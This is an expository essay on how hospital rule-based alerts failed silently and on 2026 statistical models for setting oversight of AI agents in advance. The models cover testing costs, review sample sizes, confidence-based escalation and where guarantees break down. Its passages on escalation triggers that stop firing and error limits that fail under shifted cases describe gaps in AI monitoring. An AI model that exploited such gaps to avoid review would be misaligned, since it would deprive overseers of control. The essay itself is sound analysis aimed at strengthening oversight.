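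Columbia-Presbyterian Medical Center in New York wrote its rules in the Arden Syntax, a standard language for medical rules. Each rule is a separate module with a data slot that fetches information from the patient's record, a logic slot that tests whether the rule applies, and an action slot that specifies what to do, such as sending a message. Jenders, Huang and colleagues (1998), in *Evolution of a knowledge base for a clinical decision support system*, traced 156 modules that the hospital developed over 78 months and used in practice. They counted 2,020 versions and 5,528 changed statements, or about 13 versions and 35 changed statements per module.

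The logic accounted for 38.7 percent of the changes, the data slot, which controls how the modules obtained their data, for 27.4 percent, and the action slot for 17.8 percent. These figures don't show why the changes were made. An editor might raise the threshold in a rule that warns of high blood potassium because of a new study, because clinicians complained about too many alerts, or because the original number was a typing error, and all three edits would count as changes to the logic. Changes to the data slot are more likely to have had local causes, because hospitals store their records differently.

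Rule bases outside medicine also changed rapidly. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system, XCON, to check customers' computer orders and work out how the parts fitted together. By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, and roughly half of them changed every year. A manufacturer's products change much faster than the symptoms of diseases, so the difference from QMR is what we would expect if upkeep depends mainly on how quickly the subject changes.

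### Changes that had nothing to do with medicine

A medically correct rule can stop working because of a change elsewhere in the hospital's software. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, looked for such failures at Oregon Health and Science University. One of them inspected graphs of how often each of 226 alerts had appeared over five years and picked out 21 that looked odd. The group then searched edit records and questioned staff to find out what had happened. They confirmed four malfunctions, none of which the hospital's analysts or clinicians had identified before.

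One alert made physicians order the blood thinner enoxaparin through a form that recorded who was managing the treatment. The alert appeared only if they selected a dummy entry in the drug list. In 2015, during routine maintenance, pharmacy staff created a new list that contained the real drug instead. Physicians then ordered the real drug, and the alert almost stopped appearing. Another alert prompted for the height of cancer patients, which determines many chemotherapy doses. It was tied to a department that existed in the software mainly for scheduling and billing. When that department became inactive, the alert stopped, although the hospital still had cancer patients.

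A third alert reminded staff to give flu vaccinations before patients went home. An analyst switched it off after each flu season and had to remember to switch it on again. In two seasons the analyst was on leave, and nobody else switched it on. The fourth malfunction involved an alert for patients with heart disease who were not taking a drug to prevent clots. In October 2010 somebody expanded the list of drugs that would suppress the alert. This should have reduced the number of alerts, but it at least doubled. The number later fell again, and the pharmacy specialists could not explain either change.

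The first three failures had little to do with clinical knowledge. The people who rebuilt the drug list and retired the department were doing routine work and apparently did not know that a rule depended on what they changed. An expert checking the rules for medical accuracy would have found no errors.

Rules can also depend on a wrong assumption about what the hospital's data mean. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* describes hospitals that ran out of pneumococcal vaccine but whose software had no record of the shortage, so it could still encourage clinicians to order the vaccine. At one site, the medication list recorded what the pharmacy had dispensed, so a patient might not be taking a drug on the list. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) collects nine cases from several healthcare organisations in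 which alerts misfired or failed to appear because of how the rules handled the route by which a patient receives a drug. A common mistake was to include routes that don't carry the drug through the whole body, so a rule meant for tablets and injections might treat a skin cream as if it had the same effect.

### Alerts that fell silent

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had its own record system, and researchers there could read the source code and question the people who maintained the rules. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) used this access in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* to reconstruct four failures in detail. They estimated how many alerts were missing or extra by projecting the normal daily rate across each period of malfunction.

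| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated effect | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | New internal code for the drug | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missing | By chance, during a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Two conditions added, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing | Researchers graphed past alerts |
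| Reminders throughout the system | Software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Many users reported it immediately |
| Drugs to prevent clots in heart patients | Failure of a separate drug classification service | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users began reporting it almost immediately |

Amiodarone treats irregular heartbeats but often disturbs the thyroid gland, so the hospital wanted an annual thyroid test for everyone taking it. The alert identified these patients by the drug's code, 40. In November 2009 the code became 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code in their records, so the alert continued to appear for them. New patients had the new code, but they were not due for an alert until they had taken the drug for a year, so the error had no visible effect until then. After that the number of alerts fell slowly, as patients with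 the old code stopped taking the drug and new patients replaced them.

Adam Wright discovered the problem in February 2013, more than three years after it began, while showing the alert to others as an example of what the system could do. Staff fixed it the next day by adding one number to the rule.

The lead alert failed because somebody had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status without specifying which values should count. The software treated an empty condition as false, so the rule could never apply. Wright and colleagues suspect that an engineer meant to edit a different rule. Somebody later removed the two conditions, again without recording the change, and the alert resumed. The manual log had no entry for this rule after 2006, and a software fault had corrupted the automatic log. The researchers had to restore backup tapes to find out what the rule had contained.

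The hospital focused its testing on the rule that an engineer intended to change and had no routine for checking that the other rules still worked. MYCIN's builders had done this in the 1970s by running their old cases overnight. Wright and colleagues recommend such tests after every change to a rule and every major upgrade, preferably by someone other than the person who made the change. Kassakian and colleagues agree about direct edits to rules, but they consider it impractical to retest every rule whenever any part of a hospital's software changes, because such changes happen constantly.

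The two failures that produced extra alerts drew attention quickly. After the upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained suggestions for a mammogram, a Pap smear and a cholesterol test, which any clinician could see was wrong. But a clinician who opened a two-year-old's record while the lead alert was broken saw nothing unusual, and would have noticed the missing reminder only if they remembered the lead test themselves.

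We can't tell from the counts how many patients went without a test, because the same alert could appear several times in one visit and many clinicians may have ordered the test without a reminder. Wright and colleagues also didn't measure whether anyone was harmed.

An escalation trigger for an AI agent could fail in the same way. Suppose a trigger requires approval whenever the agent uses a particular payment tool, and a developer renames the tool. The agent then stops asking for approval to use it, and its supervisor gets fewer interruptions. To the supervisor, this looks the same as if the agent had fewer risky payments to make.

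### How common such failures are

Brigham and Women's had more rules than most hospitals and more advanced methods for managing them, so it could have had more or fewer malfunctions than is typical. To check, Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the physicians responsible for clinical software at their institutions. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Eighteen named upgrades of the record system as a cause, and 18 named changes to codes or data fields. The officers responded to a request on a professional mailing list, and those who had seen a malfunction may have been more willing to answer.

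Users had reported malfunctions at 24 of the 29 institutions, while ongoing testing had found them at only nine. But users mostly report alerts that are plainly wrong, so a hospital that relies on their reports will hear little about alerts that never appear. Reports may also fail to reach the right person. In Boston, users often knew about problems that surprised the software developers and the people in charge of patient safety. None of the 29 officers was totally confident that their procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence.

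*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later reported similar patterns across organisations and record systems. The same causes recurred, including updates to codes, upgrades, and trouble moving rules from one computing environment to another, along with mistakes in the original design of rules. Hospitals had still not solved the problem by 2025, when Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues published *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, which aimed to develop a method for finding and correcting faulty alerts.

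The Oregon study found four malfunctions in 8,300 months of alert operation, or roughly one for every 173 years that a single alert runs. At that rate, a hospital with 200 alerts would average just over one new malfunction a year. The true rate is probably higher, because nine of the 21 odd graphs remained unexplained after a long investigation, in part because new edits to a rule had overwritten the old version. Another eight had innocent explanations.

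Graphs of past alerts also miss some failures. If a rule never worked, its graph has no drop, and a rule that recommends an outdated treatment may appear at a steady rate for years. This method therefore finds technical faults much more easily than outdated medical advice. Change logs record only the corrections that somebody made, so a neglected knowledge base would look more stable in a log than QMR did. Hospitals also rarely publish their failures. Before 2016, Wright and colleagues could find only two reports of similar malfunctions, both more than 20 years old.

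### Control charts and sampled inspection

Staff can't study hundreds of graphs every week, but software can do some of this work. Kassakian and colleagues tested control charts, which factories use to detect when a process departs from normal. Their software flagged an alert if its weekly or monthly count was more than three standard deviations from its average. It also looked for signs of slower changes, such as eight consecutive counts on the same side of the average.

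The method suited 154 of the 226 rules, and the others had no stable period to serve as a baseline. The charts flagged 18 of the 19 odd alerts to which the researchers could apply them, but they also flagged 44 alerts that had looked normal to the reviewer. An analyst would therefore have had 62 alerts to investigate, and most of those investigations would have found nothing wrong. The charts detected three of the four confirmed malfunctions. They missed the one in the flu alert, which was seasonal and so had no steady level to compare with.

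To learn whether a system's alerts are correct, people have to check a sample of its output and record the errors; counting the alerts isn't enough. GermWatcher, an expert system in St. Louis, examined laboratory cultures for signs of infections that patients had caught in hospital. Infection-control nurses reviewed its output as part of their daily work and changed any result they disagreed with. Michael Kahn and colleagues used the rate of disagreement to follow the program's performance between formal evaluations, and found that the rate fell after each round of corrections to the rules. They also adapted the p-chart, a control chart that tracks the proportion of errors in successive samples.

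If the usual error rate is p and each sample contains n cases, the chart's limits are p ± 3√(p(1−p)/n). Suppose reviewers inspect 200 cases a month and normally find errors in 5 percent of them. The standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or 1.54 percentage points, so the limits are 5 ± 4.6 percent, or 0.4 and 9.6 percent. Nineteen errors in a month (9.5 percent) could still be chance, but someone should investigate if there are twenty (10 percent).

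The sample size determines how much deterioration the chart can detect. If the true error rate doubles to 10 percent, a monthly sample of 200 has slightly better than an even chance of crossing the upper limit. With only 50 cases a month, the upper limit rises to 14.2 percent, and the chance of crossing it falls to about one in eight. The error rate could then stay at double its normal level for most of a year before the chart gave a signal. The same calculation applies to organisations that inspect samples of output from today's medical AI.

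Reviewers also need to sample patients who had no alert, because if they inspect only alerts, they will never see a child who should have had a lead test but for whom no alert appeared. Problems are usually rarer among patients without alerts, so that sample has to be larger. The chart also takes the usual error rate as its standard, so a system that has always been wrong in 5 percent of cases stays within the limits, and somebody still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

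### GARVAN-ES1 and ripple-down rules

The Garvan Institute in Sydney had more success with GARVAN-ES1, a system that added comments to laboratory reports on thyroid tests to help general practitioners interpret them. It went into routine use in 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. Its developers kept improving it during use until it had about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses. By then it had become difficult to maintain, according to Gaines and Compton's *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*. Each rule could affect the results of others, so a small correction for one patient might change the comments for many others.

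Paul Compton, who worked on the system, and Bob Jansen concluded that the trouble began with the usual idea of what experts do when they explain themselves. UNSW's *Ripple Down Rules* summarises their argument that experts can never explain how they reach a conclusion but can justify it in a particular context. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) describes what they had seen at the institute. Experts would look at a case, make a recommendation and, if asked, point to a few features that supported it. The features they mentioned depended on what other conclusion the questioner had in mind. With ripple-down rules, Compton and Jansen therefore ask experts only for this kind of justification.

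The rules form a branching structure, and the method has five steps:

1. The program starts with a default conclusion, such as "no thyroid disorder".
2. It tests the first rule. If the patient does not meet the conditions, it moves to an alternative rule. If the patient does meet them, it looks for exceptions to that rule and tests those.
3. The last rule whose conditions the patient meets supplies the conclusion.
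4. If the expert disagrees, the program displays the new patient next to the earlier patient who prompted that rule, and lists the differences between them.
5. The expert chooses one or more of these differences as the conditions of a new rule. The program attaches it at the point where the error occurred and stores the new patient with it.

Gaines and Compton give an example from the rebuilt thyroid system, which identifies diagnoses by number. One rule assigns diagnosis 32 when two measures of thyroid hormone are low. An exception, prompted by case 25, changes this to diagnosis 11 if the level of TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, is high. Case 41 later met the same conditions and received diagnosis 11, but the correct diagnosis was 15.

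The program compared the two patients, and three differences mattered: the record for case 41 described the patient as sick, had a different entry for whether she was ovulating, and included a high borderline TSH reading that case 25 lacked. The expert chose the first difference as the condition for the new exception, which assigns diagnosis 15 to sick patients who would otherwise receive diagnosis 11. The patient in case 25 was not sick and keeps diagnosis 11.

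With ripple-down rules, only one rule decides each case, so a new rule can affect only those patients who would have received their conclusion from the rule it corrects. The expert adding it doesn't have to know how the other 500 or so rules work, or choose a certainty factor that fits with theirs. This gives the rules the independence that MYCIN's builders had hoped for.

The comparison protects only patients whose cases were stored, not others whom the program had diagnosed correctly. The expert in the example could have required all three differences, or a different one. By choosing sickness alone, the expert changed the diagnosis for every future sick patient who reaches that rule, and diagnosis 11 may be right for some of them. If the new rule is too broad, somebody has to notice the next error and add an exception to the exception. In the pure form of the method, nobody deletes or edits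 an old rule.

When two patients have identical data but need different diagnoses, the expert can collect more information or introduce a new kind of observation that distinguishes them. Gaines and Compton point out that a program learning rules from a fixed database can't do this. MYCIN would have needed the same kind of addition in McCarthy's cholera case.

When the developers rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 in this way, it needed about 550 rules, each simpler than before. They could develop ten rules an hour, up from about two a day. Part of that gain probably came from rebuilding a system whose medical content they had already worked out, and the figures come from the people who invented the method. Even so, previous experience probably doesn't explain all of such a large gain, since the developers had the same experience when they were adding two rules a day to the old version.

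### PEIRS

A new system, PEIRS (the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System), was a harder test of the method. It wrote comments on several kinds of laboratory report, including thyroid tests and blood gas measurements. According to Richards, it was the first system built with ripple-down rules to enter routine use. In nine months its users created more than 950 rules, or about five per working day, a much faster rate than MYCIN's. One staff pathologist did all the maintenance as part of his normal duties, without programming skills or a knowledge engineer.

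Compton, Edwards and colleagues (1992) titled their paper on the method *Ripple down rules: Turning knowledge acquisition into knowledge maintenance*. Developers of older systems tried to finish a knowledge base and then maintain it. PEIRS did not separate these stages, because the pathologist wrote new rules by correcting wrong comments. Its 950 rules can't be compared one for one with MYCIN's, because many were corrections to earlier rules and each had to separate only a few patients from one another.

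PEIRS required less work from its expert than TEIRESIAS had from MYCIN's specialists. The pathologist already interpreted laboratory reports as part of his job, so he didn't have to hold special consultations to look for errors. To correct one, he only had to choose from a list of differences between two patients. In *Distributing knowledge maintenance for clinical decision-support systems*, Geissbuhler and Miller (1999) propose a related approach for large hospitals. Each part of the maintenance would go to the people with the relevant expertise, to keep the knowledge accurate and current as the system grows.

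PEIRS let only one rule decide each case. This made the rules easy to manage but caused the system's main difficulty, because a report that needed two separate comments required a rule that combined them. If ten comments about one test could occur with any of ten comments about another, the pathologist might eventually have to write rules for 100 combinations. Compton's group later developed a version in which several rules can each contribute a conclusion. By the mid-2000s, according to UNSW, one pathology laboratory had built more than 16,000 rules, and its pathologists still wrote them as a small addition to their ordinary work.

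Laboratory reports suit this approach unusually well. They contain a fairly fixed set of measurements, an expert can judge a comment in moments, and the general practitioner still decides on treatment. A wrong comment does little harm if the pathologist corrects it before the report goes out. The method would be much riskier for a system that acts immediately, because each new rule begins with an error in a real case.

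The number of rules also doesn't measure how many errors remained. A pathologist can correct only the comments he reads and recognises as wrong. In pathology, Richards notes, the most common conclusion is that the results are normal and need no comment, so developers often make this the default. A program that has no rule for a rare disorder will then leave the patient's report without a comment, like thousands of normal ones. The pathologist will find that error only if he also reads the reports without comments.

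## What formal models say oversight set in advance can guarantee, and at what cost

The pathologist who maintained PEIRS could correct its mistakes as they came up. Someone who writes rules for an AI agent and then steps back has to decide beforehand how much checking is enough, and whether it takes fewer resources than watching the agent work. In 2026, researchers published several mathematical models relevant to these decisions. Such models give the conditions under which a saving or a guarantee holds, but they can't show that a particular agent will behave well.

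### The break-even point

*Human-on-the-Bridge* contains a simple cost model for testing agents before release, rather than supervising them live. Experts write the test material in advance, including background on the field, traps that put the agent under pressure, scoring guidelines, audit rules, and instructions for handling testing software failures. The material also describes "jurors" who each judge from one point of view, such as privacy. A language model then uses it to hold long conversations with the agent and score them.

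For a financial agent, an expert might write a trap in which a customer pushes for an unsuitable investment, and an audit rule that requires the agent to log the conversation. Software alone can check the log, but a juror's safety score depends partly on which language model is used as the juror.

A company can reuse the material each time it changes the agent, so the cost of writing it is spread over many tests. If a person reviewed every test instead, N tests would cost N × C_h. With the prepared material, they cost C_c + N × C_e + r × N × C_r. The two totals are equal when the number of tests is

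N* = C_c / (C_h − C_e − rC_r)

- C_c is the one-time cost of writing the material.
- C_h is the cost of having a person review one test run.
- C_e is the cost of one automated run.
- r is the share of automated runs that a person still has to review.
- C_r is the cost of each of those reviews.

The denominator is the saving per run. Suppose the material costs $60,000, a human review costs $50, an automated run costs $2, and one run in ten needs a further review at $80. The saving is 50 − 2 − 8 = $40 per run, so the material pays for itself after 1,500 runs. If half the runs need further review, the saving drops to $8 and the break-even point rises to 7,500 runs. At six runs in ten, there is no saving. The saving therefore depends heavily on how well the experts anticipated the agent's behaviour, because unforeseen behaviour sends more runs back to a person.

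These figures are invented, and the paper reports no measured costs. Its author, Fouad Bousetouane, works for ProofAgent.ai, the firm behind the testing software. He has not yet run the tests without the experts' material to measure how many failures that material helps detect, so the benefit of spending the $60,000 is unknown.

The formula assumes that automated testing is as good as human review. If it misses one more serious failure in every 1,000 runs than human review does, and each failure costs the company $20,000, the average cost of a run rises by $20. This halves the saving and doubles the break-even point to 3,000 runs.

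We can apply the same arithmetic to live supervision by letting N count an agent's actions. Approving a short email might cost 50 cents of someone's time instead of $50. If the other costs per run also fall to a hundredth, the saving is 40 cents a message, and the material pays for itself after 150,000 messages. An agent handling 30 messages an hour, eight hours a day, 250 days a year would take two and a half years to send that many. One user could seldom justify the expense, but a large organisation could share it among many users. However, the more people share a set of rules, the less those rules can reflect any one person's priorities, such as the research leader's wish to put her students first.

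### Adding upkeep

The break-even formula leaves out maintenance. If experts have to redo a share m of the material each year, at a proportional cost, upkeep costs m × C_c a year. In the example, redoing half the material costs $30,000 a year, so at $40 saved per run, the company needs 750 runs a year to cover upkeep.

Only the runs beyond that number repay the original cost. If the company makes V runs a year, it recovers its $60,000 after C_c / (V × saving − m × C_c) years. At 1,500 runs a year this takes two years, whereas it would take one if upkeep were free. At 1,000 runs it takes six years instead of one and a half, and at 750 or fewer the company never recovers the money.

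XCON's rules changed about that fast. At 3 percent a year, the top of Miller's range for the findings of a disease, 45 runs would cover the upkeep. An agent's rules refer to software tools, models and office procedures, which probably change more like computer parts than like diseases.

*Agent Calibration under Deployment Change*, by researchers at PwC China and Tsinghua University, includes maintenance in a fuller cost model. The model starts with the cost of setting up the agent, then adds costs for each later period, which cover labour for maintenance and review, computing for training and search, fixed running costs, the cost of each task, and the cost of failures. The researchers use it to compare two ways of maintaining an agent, but they have not measured a break-even point for either. They warn that saving time doesn't always save money, since a reviewer with less to review may still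 draw the same salary.

### How many reviews support an error limit

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) shows how an organisation could establish that a cheaper AI system is good enough before releasing its answers without reviewing each one. Experts judge a sample of pilot answers right or wrong, and the organisation uses their judgments to choose a rule for releasing later answers.

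In the simplest case, the system follows one fixed rule and experts find no errors in a pilot. If the true error rate is 1 percent, each answer has a 99 percent chance of being right, and n independent answers are all right with probability 0.99ⁿ. For 100 answers this is 37 percent, so a pilot of that size could easily find no errors even though the rule is wrong 1 percent of the time. For 299 answers the probability is just under 5 percent. An organisation that finds no errors in 299 independent reviews can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent.

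For any other limit α, the number of clean reviews must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α). A limit of 0.1 percent requires 2,995, about ten times as many as a limit of 1 percent. The 95 percent describes how reliable the procedure is. If the true rate were 1 percent or higher, a pilot sized for the 1 percent limit would come out clean at most one time in 20.

Each error raises the number of reviews needed to support the 1 percent limit, to 473 with one error and 628 with two. The organisation has to set the number of reviews before the pilot starts, because if it keeps extending the pilot until the result looks good enough, it will approve bad systems more often than the stated 5 percent.

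An agent whose error rate is within the limit can still fail the test. With a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 reviews without an error. A failed test may therefore mean that the organisation has too little evidence, rather than that the agent is unsafe.

### Choosing which answers to release

Cho and Sun apply this kind of test to a system in which one language model, the generator, writes an answer, and another, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1 and gives feedback. If the score is below a threshold, the generator tries again. A release rule sets the threshold and the maximum number of attempts. The first answer to reach the threshold goes out without human review. If no answer reaches it within that limit, a human expert takes over the task, a form of escalation.

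It might seem safe to keep raising the threshold until the errors disappear, but a higher threshold can produce more errors. Cho and Sun construct an example with three tasks in which the error rate is one third at a low threshold, two thirds at a higher one, and zero at the highest. At the middle threshold, the verifier rejects a correct early answer to one of the tasks and then accepts a wrong later one. The verifier's scores alone therefore can't establish that a rule is safe, so experts have to judge the answers. The procedure has five steps:

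1. The organisation assigns each pilot task at random to one of the thresholds and runs the system until an answer reaches it or the attempts run out.
2. An expert judges each answer that reached its threshold.
3. For every combination of threshold and attempt limit, the organisation counts the answers that the rule would have released and the errors among them. It then calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were exactly at the limit.
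4. It approves the rules for which this probability is small enough, after a correction for the number of rules tested.
5. It chooses the approved rule that releases the most answers. If it approved none, every task goes to a human.

The correction matters because three thresholds and ten attempt limits make 30 rules, and if the organisation accepted a 10 percent risk of wrongly approving each one, it could easily approve a bad rule by luck. The procedure divides a single 10 percent risk among all 30. To meet a 5 percent error limit, a rule tested alone would need 45 clean reviews. With the correction, 88 are enough for a rule that allows all ten attempts. The organisation can then be 90 percent confident that the rule it chose keeps errors among released answers within the limit.

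Cho and Sun tried the procedure on 8,495 questions about company financial reports, again with a 5 percent limit and 90 percent confidence. In the calibration data, 11.35 percent of answers were still wrong after ten attempts, so the organisation could not have released every answer and stayed within the limit. A rule that required five scores in a row of at least 0.95 also exceeded the limit on new questions, where it released 76.9 percent of answers and 5.72 percent of those were wrong.

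With 1,000 expert judgments, the procedure approved a rule in only 3 of 30 repetitions. With 5,000, it chose the same rule in 29 of 30. This rule, which required a perfect score from the verifier within ten attempts, released 25 percent of answers, of which 1.2 percent were wrong. The two lower thresholds each released more than 80 percent of answers, so only about one expert judgment in eight concerned the rule the procedure eventually chose.

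A rule that releases a quarter of the answers saves experts from doing one task in four. Experts judged 5,000 answers in the pilot, so the organisation would have to process 20,000 tasks before the rule saved them that many. It would recover their time sooner if doing a task takes longer than judging an answer. The study took its "expert" judgments from the benchmark's grading rules, which the researchers corrected with help from an AI system. It therefore tested the statistics, but not whether real experts could supply 5,000 consistent judgments.

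The number of judgments required depends mainly on the margin between the true error rate and the limit, and grows roughly with the inverse square of that margin. In Cho and Sun's simulations, a margin of 5 percentage points took 600 judgments and a margin of 1 point took 16,300. On a harder set of financial questions, only 1.48 percent of the answers released by the same perfect-score rule were wrong. With 800 judgments, the rule was still never approved under a 5 percent limit, but it was approved in 22 of 30 repetitions under a 10 percent limit.

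Cho and Sun also prove that no procedure can avoid this inverse-square growth. Two systems can produce the same answers with the same scores and differ only in how many of those answers experts would accept. Running the systems more often can't distinguish them, so the organisation has to pay for more expert judgments. A better agent needs fewer of these judgments because it leaves a wider margin below the limit.

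### Comparing escalation policies on saved runs

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, ask how much human review an agent and its reviewers need to reach a required reliability together. The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, tested 16 agents on 750 questions about hospital records. One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the record, applies the clinical standard, and gives a verdict with a stated confidence. Under the escalation policy, the organisation accepts verdicts at or above some confidence level and sends the rest to a clinician.

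The agent finishes its work before anyone decides whether to escalate, so changing the threshold doesn't change what the agent did. Chatrath and colleagues can therefore run each agent once, save its verdicts and confidence levels, and work out what would have happened under any threshold. The overall reliability is c × a + (1 − c) × h, where c is the share of cases in which the policy accepts the agent's verdict, a is the probability that an accepted verdict is right, and h is the probability that reviewers get an escalated case right. The researchers assumed h was 90 percent, because no clinicians reviewed the escalated cases.

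The study used half the cases to choose a threshold and the other half to test it. An agent passed only if the lower 95 percent confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 both passed, but with different amounts of review.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Cases sent to review | 29.6% | 39.2% |
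| Accuracy of accepted verdicts | 84% | 78% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lower confidence bound | 82.6% | 79.7% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy at which it still passes | 67.7% | 80.5% |

The reliability formula puts the accuracy of Sonnet 5's accepted verdicts at (0.856 − 0.296 × 0.9) / 0.704, or about 84 percent. GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate without review, but its stated confidence was a poorer guide to which of its verdicts were wrong. Given one right and one wrong verdict picked at random, Sonnet 5 gives the right one higher confidence about 68 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60 percent, counting ties as half. With GPT-5.4, reviewers therefore spent more of their time on verdicts that were already right, and more wrong verdicts were accepted.

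Both agents were well above the 76 percent target, partly because the researchers added a safety margin of 5 points when they chose the thresholds. Across all the targets they tried, 95 percent of policies passed the second half of the test with this margin and only 46 percent without it. The margin helps because a threshold that just meets the target on the cases used to choose it often does so partly by luck.

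An agent whose confidence is a better guide to its errors can still need more human review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better, but humans had to review 61.9 percent of Qwen's cases and only 33.9 percent of MiniMax's. An agent that states only a few levels of confidence allows only a few review thresholds, and the nearest one for Qwen gave far more reliability than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro used just five levels and could meet the target only by sending every case to a human. The gap between 39.2 and 29.6 percent could therefore be quite different at another target.

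The study assumes that reviewers are wrong one time in ten, so no policy in it could exceed 90 percent reliability, even one that sent them every case. Reviewers may do worse than usual on escalated cases, which tend to be the hard ones.

Replay stops working when a person intervenes before the agent has finished. Suppose a supervisor stops a mail agent from declining a student's request, and the student then writes again with more detail. The saved run doesn't contain the second message, so it can't show how the agent would have responded. Chatrath and colleagues say that an organisation has to run or simulate each policy that allows such interventions separately, and they leave large-scale tests to future work. Much of an agent's work involves such exchanges, so replay can compare policies for only part of what people want agents to do.

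### When the guarantee no longer applies

The guarantee assumes that later cases come from the same mixture as the pilot cases. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a paper on controlling errors in agents' tool calls, shows that if they don't, the new error rate is at most the old limit plus the distance between the two mixtures. This distance is the largest difference in the probability the two mixtures give to any group of cases. If one new case in ten is of a kind the pilot never contained, the distance is 0.1, and a limit of 1 percent becomes 11 percent. The bound helps only if somebody knows how large the change is, and an organisation that has just met an unfamiliar kind of case usually doesn't.

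Experiments suggest that such changes are a practical problem. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested a common method for setting a threshold from labelled cases. When the test cases followed the calibration cases in order, for example by publication date, a fixed threshold exceeded its error limit in 15 of 25 set-ups. Continually adjusting the threshold reduced this to one. But when the test cases came from a different collection of data, both methods exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 runs. The underlying error rates in that collection were 40 to 84 percent and the limit was 10 percent, so only a system that refused nearly everything could have complied.

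Methods fixed in advance can exceed their error limits when only the order of the cases changes. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) rearranged medical and mathematics questions so that, for instance, easy ones came before hard ones. Several fixed methods then exceeded their limits in all ten runs. In one arrangement, the error rate reached 14.6 percent under a limit of 5 percent. A method that kept updating its threshold stayed within its limits throughout. But updating the threshold requires someone to keep judging the system's recent answers while it works, which reduces the work saved by setting oversight in advance.

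An agent can also meet an overall error limit while having a much higher error rate for one group. If a group makes up a share p of the cases, an overall limit of α only guarantees that the group's error rate is at most α/p. Suppose students send 5 percent of the messages a mail agent handles. The agent could mishandle 20 percent of theirs and still meet an overall limit of 1 percent. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* recommends a separate limit for each type of case, but this would only protect students as a group if someone first defined them as a type.

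Some published guarantees are also weaker than they sound. The one in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) holds only on average over all the sets of calibration cases an organisation might have drawn, so the set it did draw may give a threshold that exceeds the limit. Cho and Sun's guarantee is stronger because it limits the chance that the organisation ends up with a rule that exceeds the limit.

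### Repeated runs and dependent steps

The 299 reviews must come from 299 independent tasks. Suppose testers run an agent ten times on each of 30 cases and find no errors in the 300 reviews. If the agent tends to do the same thing each time it sees a case, they have little more than 30 independent observations, which support only the claim that the error rate is below about 9.5 percent. Cho and Sun allow attempts within a task to depend on one another, but the tasks themselves must be independent. They may not be when an agent works for one person all week, because what it does on Monday affects the messages it receives on Tuesday.

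A limit on errors per step is also much weaker than a limit on errors per task. If tasks have 20 steps and each step independently has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, about 18 percent of tasks will contain at least one error. An organisation that cares about errors per task therefore needs its pilot reviewers to judge whole tasks.

Correcting one step can invalidate many others. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* describes a report that needs monthly figures when the agent has only weekly totals. A week can span two months, so the agent has to use the daily records or an approved estimation method. If someone corrects this conversion, every total, ratio, table and written conclusion that depends on it needs checking again. The paper recommends keeping a map of these dependencies, and rechecking the whole report if the map is unreliable. The hospital staff had no such map when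 they replaced enoxaparin's dummy entry in the drug list.

### Whose judgment counts as correct

Cho and Sun define an error by a single yes-or-no standard, but the judges in MYCIN's meningitis evaluation shared no such standard. If one of them had approved 299 prescriptions in a row, that would have been evidence that this judge would rarely reject a prescription, but not that the other seven would rarely reject one.

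Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer notices only half of an agent's errors, a clean record of 299 reviews supports a true error rate below 2 percent rather than 1 percent. More reviews by the same person don't correct this, because they only give a more precise estimate of how often the agent makes errors that person notices.

*Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* suggests keeping disagreements visible instead of merging them into one score. An unresolved conflict about a mandatory requirement would prevent the agent from qualifying until someone with authority settles it. This avoids hiding the conflict in an average, but it could be slow in a field where experts often disagree. An organisation could appoint one person to decide, as the MYCIN group did with its "czar", but the guarantee would then be that the agent meets that person's standard.

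### Qualifying a changed agent again

Cho and Sun's guarantee covers one fixed generator and one fixed verifier. If the organisation replaces either model, the guarantee lapses, even if the new model is better on average. In an example from *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change*, one model classified 75 of 100 requests correctly and its replacement 79. The new model got seven requests right that the old one had got wrong, but got three wrong that the old one had got right. If one of those three had to reach a human, the change would be a serious loss despite the higher score.

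Chance may account for some of these differences. The paper cites a comparison by Liu and Han in which 13 percent of difficult coding tasks typically changed between pass and fail when the researchers ran the same system again. Ten changes in 100 requests is a lower rate, though the tasks are very different. An organisation that wants to know what a new model has changed should therefore also rerun the old one.

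How much work a change requires depends on what changed. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- If only the required reliability or the cost of review changes, the organisation can recalculate the policy from saved runs.
- If the definition of success changes, it can score the saved runs again, as long as they contain everything the new definition needs.
- If the agent, its tools or the kinds of case change materially, it has to run the agent again and repeat the whole test.

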